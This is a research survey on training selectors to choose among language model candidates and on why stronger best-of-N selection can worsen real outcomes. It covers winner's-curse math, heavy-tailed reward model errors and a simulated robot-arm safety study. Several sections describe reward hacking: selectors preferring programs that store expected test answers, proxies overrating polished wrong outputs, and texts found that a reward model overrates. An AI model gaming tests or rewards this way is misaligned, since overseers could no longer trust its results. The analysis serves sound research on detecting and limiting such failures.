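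Strong but not unanimous majorities made up 40% of cases, and about a quarter of them were wrong. They accounted for more than three times as many errors as ties did. These errors are hard to correct because the vote is itself evidence, as *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) points out. A selector should overturn the vote only when it has stronger evidence for another answer.

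### An earlier case from computer vision

Researchers had trained models directly on evaluation scores before they trained selectors of this kind. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) took models trained to imitate labelled examples and trained them further with REINFORCE, using the evaluation metric or a close substitute as the reward. In object detection, where a model draws boxes around the objects in a picture, the standard accuracy score rose from 39.2% to 54.3%. In a task where the model assigns every pixel to an object or background region, the score rose from 43.1% to 46.1%.

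These models are generators, so the size of their gains is weak evidence of what a selector would gain. The experiments on image captions are more relevant. A large pool of captions from the model before tuning contained some very good ones, but the model's own probabilities were poor at identifying them. Pinto and colleagues found that even the most probable of 10,000 captions was much worse than an ordinary caption from the tuned model. Tuning makes good captions more common, while a trained selector would learn to find them in the pool without changing the generator.

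The method of turning a metric into a reward also applies to training a selector. Object detection metrics are computed over a whole set of images, but REINFORCE needs a reward for each output. Pinto and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for each object it found and subtracted 0.3 for each duplicate box, with some refinements. This reward differed from the metric, but the two rose together throughout training. A selector would need a similar substitute if its designers cared about a metric that can only be computed over many choices.

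Pinto and colleagues also trained a model that colours black-and-white photographs, using a reward for vivid and varied colours. The share of vivid pixels rose from 46% to 97%. The reward does not measure whether the colours are right, and Pinto and colleagues warn that a model may exploit weaknesses in how its reward is defined.

### How much of the gain needs reinforcement learning?

The mathematics studies compare their trained models with voting, prompting and existing reward models, but not with supervised training on the same labels. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning rather than from training in general. *TRACE* (2026) takes the supervised approach, training a selector for search agents on labels that mark each candidate's answer as right or wrong.

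Two studies from late 2026 compare the methods more directly, with different results. *From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes Yuanbao Search, a Tencent search engine in which a language model writes an answer from a few documents. A selector with 8 billion parameters picks 3 to 8 documents from about 20. Another language model determines the selector's reward by scoring the chosen set against a rubric, which lists what the documents for that query should contain or avoid.

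Human judges blindly compared answers from the new and old selectors on live queries. The share of answers they rated better with the new selector exceeded the share they rated worse by 4.8 percentage points. The old selector had no training on the rubric, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

In an offline test, the old selector scored 9.45 for the usefulness of its documents. A selector trained to imitate a stronger model scored 9.70, and one trained with GRPO alone scored 9.68. Combining GRPO with imitation of the best attempt in each group gave 9.73. Supervised imitation of the stronger model, without reinforcement learning, therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the largest improvement.

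Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found a larger benefit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to repair software and write tests for its repairs. The system uses those tests to choose among eight candidate repairs, so reinforcement learning trains the verifier rather than the rule for choosing.

Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning raised the share of problems for which the system chose a correct repair from 33.5% to 50.5%. Much of this increase came from better candidates, since the share of problems with at least one correct candidate rose from 46.7% to 60.7%. If the system had not improved at choosing, better candidates alone would have raised its success rate to about 43.5%. To isolate the verifier's effect, Mohsin and colleagues kept the original generator and replaced only the verifier, which raised the share of problems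 solved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

They also ran the verifiers on a fixed collection of labelled repairs:

| Training | Incorrect repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Supervised | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Supervised, then rewarded for correct repairs only | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Supervised, then rewarded also for tests that detect wrong repairs | 87.4% | 80.0% |

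Rewarding only correct repairs produced about a third of the improvement in rejecting wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from a reward for distinguishing correct repairs from wrong ones, which a selector must do.

The results probably differ because the supervised examples did. Yuanbao's examples demonstrated the selection task itself. Mohsin and colleagues used records of whole repair attempts, and that training never rewarded a test for rejecting a bad repair, so reinforcement learning had more room to improve performance.

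### When a fixed choice does about as well

In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied office work and similar tasks that have no answer key. They did not train a model. Their system uses language models to write checks for each task, such as recalculating a percentage in a report from the original spreadsheet, and then keeps those checks fixed.

An agent produces three candidates: an ordinary attempt, a draft revised with feedback from the checks, and an attempt that follows a suggested method. Three language models rank the candidates. The system returns the ordinary attempt unless another candidate ranks higher and fails no check that the ordinary attempt passes.

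| Way of choosing | WorkBuddy Bench Office (score out of 100) | Claw-Eval (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 80.4 | 89.1 |
| Always the revised draft | 81.1 | 91.0 |
| Selection by the ranking models | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| Perfect choice | 87.5 | 95.1 |

Selection beat a random choice on both benchmarks, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. Its lead over always returning the revised draft was 1.1 points on the office tasks (95% interval −0.3 to 2.8) and 0.5 points on Claw-Eval (−1.0 to 2.2). These intervals are compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or a small loss. On Claw-Eval, the revised draft was the best candidate, or tied for best, in 66% of rounds, while the selector picked a best candidate in 59%. The selector's average score was still slightly higher because its wrong choices lost fewer points on average.

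When one source of candidates is usually the best, always choosing that source is a strong baseline, and a selector has to beat it to be worth using. Random choice is too weak a baseline. In the mathematics experiments, all eight candidates came from the same model and no position was better than another, so the equivalent baseline was the majority vote.

*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) describes a similar problem in predicting which students will drop out of online courses. Selectors trained on logged data did worse than the best single prediction model, by an average of 1.9 points for one version, and more training data didn't close the gap.

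A learned selector can also make answers worse when requests differ from those in its training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) trained a selector only on questions with one missing fact, such as who advised a certain person. It then tested the selector on questions whose accompanying text did not contain the answer, so the language model had to rely on its own knowledge. Selection lowered the score of the model's answers from 24.0 to 2.2 because the selector discarded correct answers.

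Using a larger model is another alternative to training. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a small trained model decides which steps of a coding agent's work need checking, and a selector makes the choice at those steps. The agent solved 71.9% of tasks with the small model in both roles and 73.3% with a much larger untrained model as the selector. The difference is less than three tasks out of 202, and the larger model costs more each time it runs.

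### When training pays

Training a selector is most useful when the generator often produces a correct candidate that simple rules fail to select, as on HMMT25. It is also more useful when the selector must be small, because large models can already compare solutions when prompted. The candidates must also differ in quality. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found too little useful variation among samples of open-ended text, and every fixed-rule selector it tested did about as well as taking a single sample.

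Training also needs a reward that reliably separates good candidates from bad ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that only a few fields have anything close to this, such as mathematics with an answer key or proofs that a computer can check. In the competition problems above, the reward nearly matches the intended objective. A lucky guess earns full reward, but it would also count as correct in the competition.

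The reward is less accurate in software than in mathematics, because wrong programs sometimes pass the tests. It is less accurate still at Yuanbao, where Lu and colleagues' scoring model agreed with human judges on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs of document sets. The large gains in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about what a selector would gain from a less accurate reward.

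## Why can stronger selection make the real result worse?

Drawing more candidates raises the winning score, but the score is only a proxy for what the user wants. As N grows, a best-of-N system chooses more often from the very top of the proxy's ranking. If the proxy overrates the candidates there, the chosen output can get worse even as its score rises. Nearly all the evidence on this effect concerns best-of-N, which is a fixed rule. Training a selector on the same proxy changes how the failure arises, and there is much less evidence about that case.

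### The winner's curse

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is usually too high, so the winner overpays, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the top-scoring candidate usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the verifier overrates it.

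Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of eight scores averages 2.01. Value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that. The winner's true value therefore averages 1.01, and its score is too high by the same amount on average. With 100 candidates, the top score averages 3.55 and the winner's true value averages 1.77.

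The winner's curse alone therefore makes the result disappointing, but the true value still rises with N. A perfect verifier would have found candidates worth 1.42 and 2.51. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors that are independent of value. The share of the winner's advantage that is real equals the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the variances of the true value and the error. That share is always positive, so the true value can fall only with a different kind of error.

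### True value at each score rank

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Let u be a candidate's score rank, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at rank u, and V(N) the average true value of the candidate that best-of-N chooses.

If no scores tie, a random candidate's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N independent ranks is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N. The derivative, N u^(N−1), is the probability density of the winner's rank. Averaging Q with these weights gives:

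V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to work out when and where selection fails. The identity implies that stretching or squashing the score scale changes nothing as long as the order stays the same, and that one large pool of labelled candidates is enough to estimate V for every N up to the size of the pool.

As an example, take a proxy that ranks candidates perfectly except at the very top. Let Q(u) = u up to rank 0.99, and let every candidate above that rank be worthless. These could be programs that trick the tests. The integral then runs only up to 0.99:

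V(N) = ∫₀^0.99 N u^N du = N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1)

| N | True value with a perfect proxy | True value with the flawed proxy | Choices from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 63% |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 95% |

The true value peaks at 0.81, at both N = 9 and N = 10. From N = 69 onwards, best-of-N does worse than picking a candidate at random. Yet the proxy puts about 98% of random pairs in the right order, if every candidate at a given rank has exactly the value Q(u). The flaw would barely lower its score on a benchmark that measures accuracy on pairs.

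The turning point comes from what one more candidate can change. It affects the result only if it beats the current winner. Gui and colleagues write the effect as:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here u^N is the probability that the current winner ranks below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the newcomer ranks above u. Their product is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of adding a fifth candidate therefore depends mostly on whether Q rises or falls around rank 0.8, and the effect of adding a hundredth depends mostly on whether it rises or falls around 0.99. In the example, early additions replace mediocre winners with good ones, while later additions mostly replace good winners with slightly better or worthless ones.

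Good results at small N do not guarantee good results at large N. Changing Q only in the top share δ of ranks changes V(N) by at most Nδ times the range of possible values. A flaw in the top 0.1% can therefore lower the result by at most 0.8% of that range at N = 8. At N = 5,000, the selected output almost always comes from that top 0.1%, so the flaw largely determines the result.

Drawing more candidates can lower the true value, V, only if Q falls somewhere. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns as selection gets stronger: V rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. Their theorem says V changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose candidates are worth 1 between ranks 0.3 and 0.9 and again above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. V is then 0.60 at N = 1, 0.72 at N = 2, 0.07 at N = 30 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so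 it changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove that V changes direction no more often than Q does, and this holds here. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has at most one peak, which makes it easier to tune N on labelled data.

### How the type of error matters

A candidate with an extremely high score may be good and somewhat overrated, or bad and greatly overrated. Which is more likely depends on how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger.

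The calculation is simple when a correct candidate is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the score adds an independent error. At score s, a correct candidate needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong one needs an error of s. The odds that the candidate is correct are the odds before scoring, multiplied by the probability density of an error of s − 1 and divided by that of an error of s. If half of all candidates are correct, the chance that a candidate with a given score is correct is:

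| Type of error | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Limit for very high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal), standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 68% | 60% | 50% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 if correct and 2 if wrong | 67% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a high score is strong evidence of a correct candidate. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, so the evidence eventually stops getting stronger as scores rise, and stronger selection stops improving the real result.

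When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some are extreme, and an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99. A score of 100 therefore gives almost no information about the candidate's true value. As N grows, best-of-N eventually does no better than a random choice. Since it does better at some smaller N, the true value of the candidates it selects must peak and then decline.

The errors in the last row are Gaussian, without heavy tails, but the verifier is less reliable on wrong candidates than on correct ones. Very high scores then come almost entirely from wrong candidates, so selection does worse than a random choice. A reward model could have errors like this if its training data included many good answers but few of the strange ways an answer can be bad.

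Gui and colleagues prove these limits for any true value with an upper and a lower bound. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier studied heavy-tailed errors without requiring these bounds. It considers a selector that accepts only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of accepted outputs back to the generator's average. If the errors are light-tailed enough and the true value has no upper limit, this average instead grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

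Heavier tails also make the decline start sooner. Student's t distribution has lighter tails when it has more degrees of freedom. For errors with this distribution, and with half the candidates correct, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. The size of the errors hardly changes the best N and mainly affects how much selection helps.

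A good overall correlation between score and value delays the decline but does not prevent it. In simulations with very heavy tails (2.5 degrees of freedom), the true value peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. By N = 512, it had fallen from its peak by 0.50 standard deviations in the first case and 0.30 in the second. When the noise was largest for bad candidates, the biggest loss was 1.94 standard deviations, which made best-of-N worse than a random choice. In one of the failing cases, the score's rank accuracy was still 83%.

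### What happens with learned reward models

Real reward models may not match any of these error types. Gao and colleagues published the first systematic study of how reward model errors affect selection, using language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and used the larger model to score the selected answers.

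The larger model's score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved away from the generator's usual outputs, which grows roughly with the logarithm of N. The average true reward, relative to the generator's, followed the formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The decline is therefore slow relative to the number of candidates. If the reward peaked at N = 100, then according to the formula it would return to its starting level at about N = 5 million. The reward in the worked example fell much faster because the top candidates were worthless.

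The true reward peaked higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences little better than chance, whatever their size. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of training data more precisely. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true rewards, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested selection among up to 8,192 candidates. The highest true reward that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship fitted the results far better than growth proportional to the number of comparisons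 or to its square root, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

A theoretical analysis gives an upper limit on the gain from selection when true rewards are normally distributed. If every preference comparison is relevant to every request, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. More preference data therefore lets a system draw more candidates safely, but each further improvement requires many times more data.

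Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward cannot explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They therefore also suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, although they note that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

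A direct search for texts that one of these models overrates found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the generator's own outputs. The generator has about a 1 in 10^582 chance of producing that text, so no realistic number of draws would find it. A verifier can therefore have flaws that an attacker could exploit but that ordinary selection never reaches.

### How often selection fails on real candidates

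In the scaling studies, one reward model judged another. Gui and colleagues instead used tasks whose answers a program can check. Each request had 32 candidates from one of four language models, and the tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and Python programming. Thirteen learned reward models scored the candidates, which gave 65 combinations of model and task. In 59 of them, the top eighth of candidates was more often correct than the average candidate. The six exceptions were all in programming:

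| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best N | Loss in correct programs from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Where the best N was 1, any selection made the result worse. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically significant rise followed by a fall.

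These failures differ from the worked example, where the proxy was excellent outside the top 1%. Rank accuracy is roughly the share of cases in which a reward model scores a correct program above a wrong one. All six models were close to or below 50%, the level expected by chance, so this ordinary measure of accuracy would have revealed the problem. Low rank accuracy also predicted where limiting N would help almost as well as the top-of-the-ranking measure did. The dangerous combination of good accuracy on average and poor accuracy at the top of the ranking occurs in the simulations, but it did not appear in practice in these experiments.

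The wrong programs at the top of the rankings looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, and more of them had valid syntax and a description of what the function does. The failures also depended on which model generated the programs. Eurus-7B's top candidates were 13 percentage points more likely than average to be correct when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less likely when Claude 3 Haiku did. A reward model that works well with one generator may therefore be unsafe with another.

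A second experiment used four reward models and 256 answers to each of about 1,800 mathematics problems. Accuracy showed no statistically reliable decline when the reward models saw both the question and the answer. But when one of them, Tulu-3 8B, received only the answer, formatted as a user's message, its accuracy on the harder problem set peaked when it chose among 4 answers and was 6.0 percentage points lower when it chose among 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The decline was no longer statistically reliable when a placeholder replaced the question and the message format stayed normal, so the unusual format may have mattered more than the missing question.

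Declines were common in the study by Gao and colleagues and rare here, but the settings were very different. Some of the proxies in that study were tiny by current standards, and its experiments went up to 60,000 candidates. Results from a pool of 32 candidates don't show what happens at N = 1,000.

### Is selecting safer than generating?

A selector can only choose among the candidates the generator produces, which limits both the good and the damage it can do. If the generator produces a harmful output with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent candidates is harmful is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is at most Nq. If q is 0.01% and N is 64, the chance of choosing a harmful output is at most 0.64%, however bad the selector is.

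By the same reasoning, no selector can make an individual output more than N times as likely as the generator did. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities for best-of-N. If F is the probability that the generator's output scores no higher than y, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-N returns y with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N. This is at most N times the generator's own probability of y, which is F − F⁻.

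There is also a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over the chosen outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made them. At rank u, this multiple is N u^(N−1). The average of log u over the winners is −1/N, so the divergence is:

log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

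The formula gives 1.2 for N = 8 and 3.2 for N = 64. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper limit, although many earlier papers treated it as exact. For example, if a generator has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with N.

Reinforcement learning on the generator has no such built-in limit, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when they added no penalty for it. Selecting is safer in this respect, but its advantage is less clear at the same gain in proxy score, where the two methods gave fairly similar true rewards and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

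The bounds are useful mainly when the harmful output is very rare. If 2% of candidates contain a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 contains it is 73%, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Wrong programs and misleading answers are often much more common than 2%. The risk also adds up across requests. In the worst case, a 0.64% chance per request makes at least one harmful choice in 1,000 requests almost certain, compared with a chance of about 10% for the generator alone.

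Repeated selection within a task weakens the bounds further. If an agent chooses among eight candidates at each of ten steps, selection can make a particular sequence of steps up to 8^10 (about a billion) times as likely. The limit Nq also relies on every candidate having the same low rate of harm, which can stop being true when a system revises its candidates to raise their scores.

A small divergence does not guarantee a good result either. In the worked example, selection among 100 candidates had a divergence of at most 3.6, yet the true value fell below that of a random choice. Kwa and colleagues prove a more extreme result for policies in general. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a divergence close to zero without being any better than the generator. It only has to produce outputs with enormous scores slightly more often.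 To raise the average reward by c, outputs that score above a threshold t need a probability of only about c/t, and the divergence required shrinks towards zero as t grows.

### When the selector is trained on the proxy

None of these experiments trained a selector by reinforcement learning. What follows is therefore an inference from how the training works.

A best-of-N system applies the verifier to each new candidate, so every error in the score can affect the choice. A trained selector usually has no access to the reward when it chooses, so it relies on what it learned from rewards in training. Errors that follow no pattern raise the scores of similar candidates on some requests and lower them on others, so they largely cancel out during training. Errors tied to a recognisable feature, such as length or a confident tone, shift scores in the same direction every time, so the selector learns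 them.

Suppose that half of all candidates are correct and the other half are polished but wrong, and that the selector can tell the two kinds apart. Each reward also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. With only two candidates to choose from, the share of correct choices is:

| Way of choosing | Average reward 0.9 if correct, 0.8 if wrong | Average reward 0.8 if correct, 0.9 if wrong |
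|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| Higher reward (best-of-2) | 55% | 45% |
| Selector that has learned the average rewards | 75% | 25% |

Training makes the selector better when the proxy is right on average and worse when it is wrong on average. When the proxy is wrong on average, its random errors sometimes lead best-of-2 to pick the correct candidate by accident. The trained selector has averaged out these errors, so it picks the wrong candidate from every mixed pair. The harm is already large at N = 2, and with eight candidates this selector would be right only when all eight were correct, which is 0.4% of the time.

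In software, a selector trained on test results could plausibly learn to prefer programs that simply store the expected answers, because these pass every time, while programs that compute their answers sometimes fail because of a formatting problem. If 5% of candidates store the answers and the selector always picks one when it can, it will pick one from 10% of pairs and 34% of sets of eight. These figures equal 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is the share of candidates that store the answers and N is the number of candidates in a set. This is the highest probability of picking such a program that any selector can reach.

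A trained selector may be less exposed than a best-of-N system to rare, extreme verifier errors, but more exposed to common, repeatable ones. A flaw that affects one candidate in 10,000 appears only about ten times among 100,000 training candidates, which may be too few for the selector to learn it. A best-of-N system applies the verifier directly, so it will still run into the flaw once N is large enough. However, a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so a large enough selector could in principle learn even its odd mistakes.

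The rank identity holds for a trained selector that scores each candidate separately and takes the highest, if Q is measured along that selector's ranking. It does not directly apply to a language model that compares all the candidates in one prompt, because the order of two candidates may depend on the others. In both cases, the probability of selecting an output is at most N times the generator's probability of producing it.

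The closest experimental evidence comes from generators. When Gao and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward, the true reward also rose and then fell. But a generator can learn to write outputs that exploit the proxy, while a selector can only pick from existing candidates, so the size of the effect in generators is a poor guide to its size in selectors.

Training on the proxy may also make a mistake harder to repair. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares weighting errors by their severity during training with learning accurate probabilities first and applying the weights afterwards. Under certain conditions, weighting errors during training makes the learned predictions less informative, and no later adjustment can restore the lost information. Learning probabilities first is then at least as good for any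 later objective.

The theory mainly covers predictions of a single yes-or-no outcome, and its conditions do not hold for every choice of costs. Gans also finds that building the costs in can be better when applying them afterwards is too demanding for the system's users. The argument suggests that a selector trained only to maximise test results may stop distinguishing between programs that compute their answers and programs that return stored ones when both earn the same reward. If the designers later discover the problem, changing how they use the selector's scores would not restore the distinction, and they would have to retrain it. In a best-of-N system, they could replace only the verifier.

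## Which failures have been measured?

A task reward can miss the intended objective in three ways, according to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. It can give the right considerations the wrong weights, measure the wrong concept, or measure the right concept over too narrow a scope. They explain the differences with road traffic, and each has a counterpart in selection:

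| Misspecification | Example in traffic | Example in selection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for hard acceleration | A robot's score counts progress too heavily against safety |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | A feed picks posts that people reply to, not posts they value |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | Tests try a program on only a few inputs |

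Pan and colleagues wrote nine misspecified rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game. They trained policies on each reward and then measured the true objective. It suffered under five of the nine rewards: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with too narrow a scope. Nine hand-written rewards are too few to show which kind of error is most dangerous.

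These policies controlled cars or insulin doses rather than choosing among candidate outputs, but the scheme also fits most selection failures. It leaves out one important kind, in which the verifier is designed to measure the right quantity but measures it badly. The most controlled experiment on selection concerns errors of this kind.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N, a fixed rule, on a simulated robot arm. The generator was π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the effect of each sequence over the next five time steps and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

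The tasks came from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a robot must move objects without grasping them wrongly or touching obstacles and simulated human hands. Khattar and colleagues ran each of 60 cases (20 instructions at three levels of difficulty) ten times. They put errors into the verifier's simulator and left the robot's actual surroundings unchanged. In one version, the simulator placed objects in the wrong positions, typically off by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

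| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Imperfect, average of all three errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Wrong positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Across all 60 cases, selecting with a faulty verifier did slightly better than not selecting. It achieved about half of the perfect verifier's gain in safe completions, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations.

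Results on some tasks got worse with more candidates. In the hardest tasks near human hands, when the verifier's arm was too strong, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a soda can and the verifier had wrong positions, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. In a task with a banana and too weak an arm, the robot always finished the task, but violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50.

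Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. The soda and banana figures also rest on only ten runs each, and the fall from 82% to 70% is a difference of six runs in 50, which could be chance. With 18 runs per task instead of ten, safe completion in the same group fell from 77% to 64%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

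Not every decline was reward hacking in the strict sense, where the proxy rises while the true result falls. In the group that fell from 82% to 70%, the average predicted reward also fell. A task with a frying pan fits the definition better, because with wrong positions, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196 while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task, but its success rate reached 100% with a perfect verifier.

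The robot can choose an unsafe action for two reasons. In an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the predicted progress outweighs the penalty. The fault is in the reward weights, so it can occur even with a perfect verifier. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation, but one occurs.

To isolate the missed choices, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from the runs with wrong positions and applied a stricter rule, which discards every candidate with a predicted violation. Any unsafe choice under this rule is one the verifier missed, so no filter that relies on the verifier's predictions can remove it. There were 95 such choices with 5 candidates to choose from and 161 with 75.

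Part of that increase may have a different cause. With 5 candidates, the rule made no choice at 268 decisions because no candidate looked safe, whereas with 75 it always chose. Those 268 decisions were probably harder than average. But missed choices also rose with the other two errors, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, although with those errors the robot made nearly the same number of choices at every N.

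One remedy they tried was soft best-of-N, which picks candidates at random but favours high scores. Candidate i has a probability proportional to exp(βRᵢ/σ), where Rᵢ is its score and σ is the typical spread of scores. A β of 0 gives a purely random choice, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N. With 75 candidates, the best settings did the following:

| Verifier error | β | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
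|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Wrong positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

These gains are probably slightly overstated, because Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β on the same cases they report. The best value also depended on the type of error, which a designer may not know.

The other remedy was to refit the weights on safety and progress so that the chosen actions scored well in the accurate simulator. In the hard tasks near human hands, soft selection completed 43 of 50 runs safely with the new weights, compared with 34 with the old ones. The benefit did not carry over to other tasks. In the 57 cases not used in the fitting, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the arm was too strong. When the arm was too weak, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations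 rose from 3.2% to 5.1%.

With wrong positions, correcting for the measurement error gave safety a fitted weight of zero, so the score did not penalize unsafe actions. Predicted violations were presumably so unreliable that ignoring them gave a better average score. Safe completion rose by about two points, but violations also rose by 0.7 points.

### Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

A test suite checks a program on only some inputs, so its scope is too narrow for a reward. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on a simple fixed rule that draws programs until one passes and uses that one. They selected programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, then checked the selected programs with a much larger set of tests.

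Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability c, and wrong but able to pass with probability f. If correct programs always pass, the first program to pass is correct with probability:

c / (c + f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. If a strong model's single attempts are correct more often than a weak model's passing programs, the weak model therefore cannot catch up by making more attempts. Several models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed, mainly on the problems with the poorest tests.

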